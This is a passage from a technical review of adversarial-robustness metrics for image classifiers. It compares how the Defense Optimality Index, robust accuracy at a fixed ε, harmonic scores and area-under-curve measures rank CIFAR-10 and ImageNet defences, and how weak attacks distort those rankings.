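Both areas run from 0 to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Suppose the pool contains models M and N, and the test set has two images:

| | Model M | Model N | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Average, or area under the curve | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
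| Index | 0.83 | 0.67 | – |

M gets the higher score because it is better over a wider range of budgets, but N is better at small budgets. With a budget of 1.5, the attacks break one of M's two images and neither of N's. With a budget of 3, they break both of N's and only one of M's.

Suppose M misclassifies a third image before any attack, so its distance there is 0, while fooling N on that image takes a change of 2. The distances then add up to 5 for M, 6 for N and 8 for the frontier, so M scores 0.63 and N scores 0.75. M's mistake reverses their order, but M would have stayed ahead if fooling it on the second image had taken a change of 6 instead of 4. Exceptional robustness on a few images can therefore make up for mistakes on unattacked images.

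The range covers every distance in the pool, so the area for each model is its average distance. Every average is divided by the same number, so the index ranks models in the same order as their average distances. Adding a model to the pool can change all the scores but not the order of the existing models. This is an advantage over the optimality score for attacks, where a new attack can change the end of the range and reverse a ranking.

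The frontier provides a scale from 0 to 100%. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the best defence, labelled C6, scored 87.7%. No defence scored 100%, so each was less robust than some other defence on at least some images.

A defence's score on this scale can also rise when the attack gets more queries. Under ℓ₀, the score of a CIFAR-10 defence called C9 rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when the limit increased from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image. More queries can only reduce C9's distances, so the frontier must have fallen even faster. The order of the defences was more stable than their scores, and was the same at all three query limits for six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm.

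The index can be computed without choosing an ε, but it still requires a choice of norm. C6, which was adversarially trained under ℓ∞, ranked first of 20 under that norm but 13th under ℓ₀, 14th under ℓ₁ and 16th under ℓ₂. C8, a defence trained under ℓ₁, ranked first under ℓ₁ and third under ℓ₀ and ℓ₂, but 16th under ℓ∞. Averaging the four scores wouldn't settle which defence is best, because that depends on what kinds of change an attacker can make.

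### How much rankings move with ε

Scionis and colleagues also tested how much a ranking at a single ε depends on the ε chosen. They ranked the defences by robust accuracy at each of the ten budgets they had used to draw AutoAttack's curves, which include RobustBench's reference value. Under ℓ₂, the highest and lowest ranks of 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences were at least five places apart. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

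This seems to conflict with another of their results. Under ℓ∞, they report only one pair of defences whose order reverses at some budget larger than the reference ε. Both results can be true because the ranks also cover budgets below the reference ε. At very small budgets, the defences rank much as they do by clean accuracy, and their order can change a lot before the budget reaches the reference ε.

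Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. At the reference ε of 4/255, AutoAttack left 53.9% of images unbroken for the ImageNet defence I3 and 53.8% for I9. The difference is one image in 1,000, so two more successful attacks on I3 would rank it below I9. Near the end of the curves, where nearly every image is broken, a few images can decide the whole order.

Even so, a single reversal beyond the reference ε looks like an undercount. Under the 12,000-query set of attacks, I3 had a robust accuracy of 54.1% at the reference ε, ahead of three other defences:

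| ImageNet defence | Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 | Defense Optimality Index |
|---|---|---|
| I3 | 54.1% | 75.0% |
| I9 | 54.0% | 83.9% |
| I10 | 53.1% | 82.0% |
| I4 | 51.3% | 79.5% |

The other three have larger areas under their curves, so each must be ahead of I3 at some other budget. If I9 were ahead only below the reference ε, its lead there would have to average more than six percentage points to explain the difference in area, and then vanish by 4/255. More likely, I9 also overtakes I3 at larger budgets. The researchers may have counted only clear reversals, but they don't state such a rule.

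The evidence that ε matters is strongest under ℓ₂, where defences moved further in the rankings. These defences were trained with different norms and budgets, which makes their curves more likely to cross. Rankings of models with similar training might be more stable.

### How a weak attack changes each score

Every score here except ART depends on an attack, so it can be wrong for the same reasons that defences are overestimated, as described earlier. Devaguptapu and colleagues' results show how this dependence can reverse a ranking. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 without adversarial training, including the standard hand-designed ResNet-18 and DARTS, which was found by automated search. The harmonic scores for attacks other than PGD can be calculated from the published accuracies.

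| Attack | ResNet-18, robust | ResNet-18, harmonic | DARTS, robust | DARTS, harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 52.4% | 67.2 | 58.5% | 73.0 |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.3% | 38.5 | 7.1% | 13.2 |
| APGD with ten restarts | 23.1% | 37.1 | 6.1% | 11.5 |

With the one-step attack, DARTS looks better than ResNet-18 on both clean accuracy and robustness, but its harmonic score under PGD is about a third of ResNet-18's. Devaguptapu and colleagues call the choice of PGD arbitrary, but using the one-step attack would have reversed this comparison.

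Even the lower figures may be too high. Guo and colleagues attacked a different CIFAR-10 network, one trained without adversarial training, at the same ε, and its robust accuracy was 0%. If a stronger attack also reduced the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 and DARTS to zero, both harmonic scores would be zero, and ResNet-18's apparent advantage would disappear.

The ratio can vary just as widely for a single model, depending on the attack. Laugros and colleagues' defended ResNet-50 scored 0.08 under ten-step PGD but 1.00 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which ran for only 40 steps. The score of 1.00 probably reflects the shortness of the attack more than the strength of the defence.

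A weak attack raises the curve used for the area and EVP, and can delay the point where it crosses the threshold. Hypervolume rises if the attack misses the lowest margin. Guo and colleagues argue that their calculation converges, but their argument assumes that PGD always finds this margin.

The Defense Optimality Index behaves differently because it scores models relative to each other. If the attacks overestimated every distance by the same factor, no score would change. But if they overestimate distances for only one model, that model's score rises and the others can fall. In the two-image example, suppose weak attacks on N find changes of 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 2. N then sets the whole frontier and scores 1.0, while M drops from 0.83 to 0.63 although its own results haven't changed.

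A complete failure is worse. If the attacks never fool one model on some image, that image has no finite distance, so the frontier never reaches zero. The guesser would cause the same problem even with perfect attacks. A benchmark therefore needs a maximum budget or a rule for excluding such models, and either choice can affect the scores.

### One number or the whole curve

If one model's accuracy curve is above another's at every ε, a score should rank it higher. The harmonic score, the area under the curve and the Defense Optimality Index all do this, but the ratio of robust to clean accuracy may not. For example, a model with 90% clean and 50% robust accuracy has a ratio of 0.56, while a model with 80% and 48% has a ratio of 0.60 despite being worse on both.

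When the curves cross, ranking defences by a single number means giving some budgets priority over others. In Scionis and colleagues' results for two CIFAR-10 defences under ℓ₂, C19 had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the reference ε of 0.5, while C9 had 58.9%. Over the whole curve, C9 was slightly ahead, with an index of 60.4% against 59.5%. The indices are almost equal, even though C19 is clearly the better choice against changes of up to 0.5 and C9 is better against some larger changes.

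The area also weights every part of the range equally, including changes that may be large enough to alter what a person sees in the image. A different range can reverse the ranking, as in the comparison of attacks A and B.

A single number is still useful for sorting a long list of models or choosing settings during training. For a final comparison, the curve and the clean accuracy are better evidence because readers can apply their own budget or threshold to them. If the application limits the attacker to a specific ε, robust accuracy at that ε is easier to interpret than any combined score. A paper that publishes a combined score should also report both accuracies, the norm, the range of ε and the attack, so that others can recalculate the score when a stronger attack appears.
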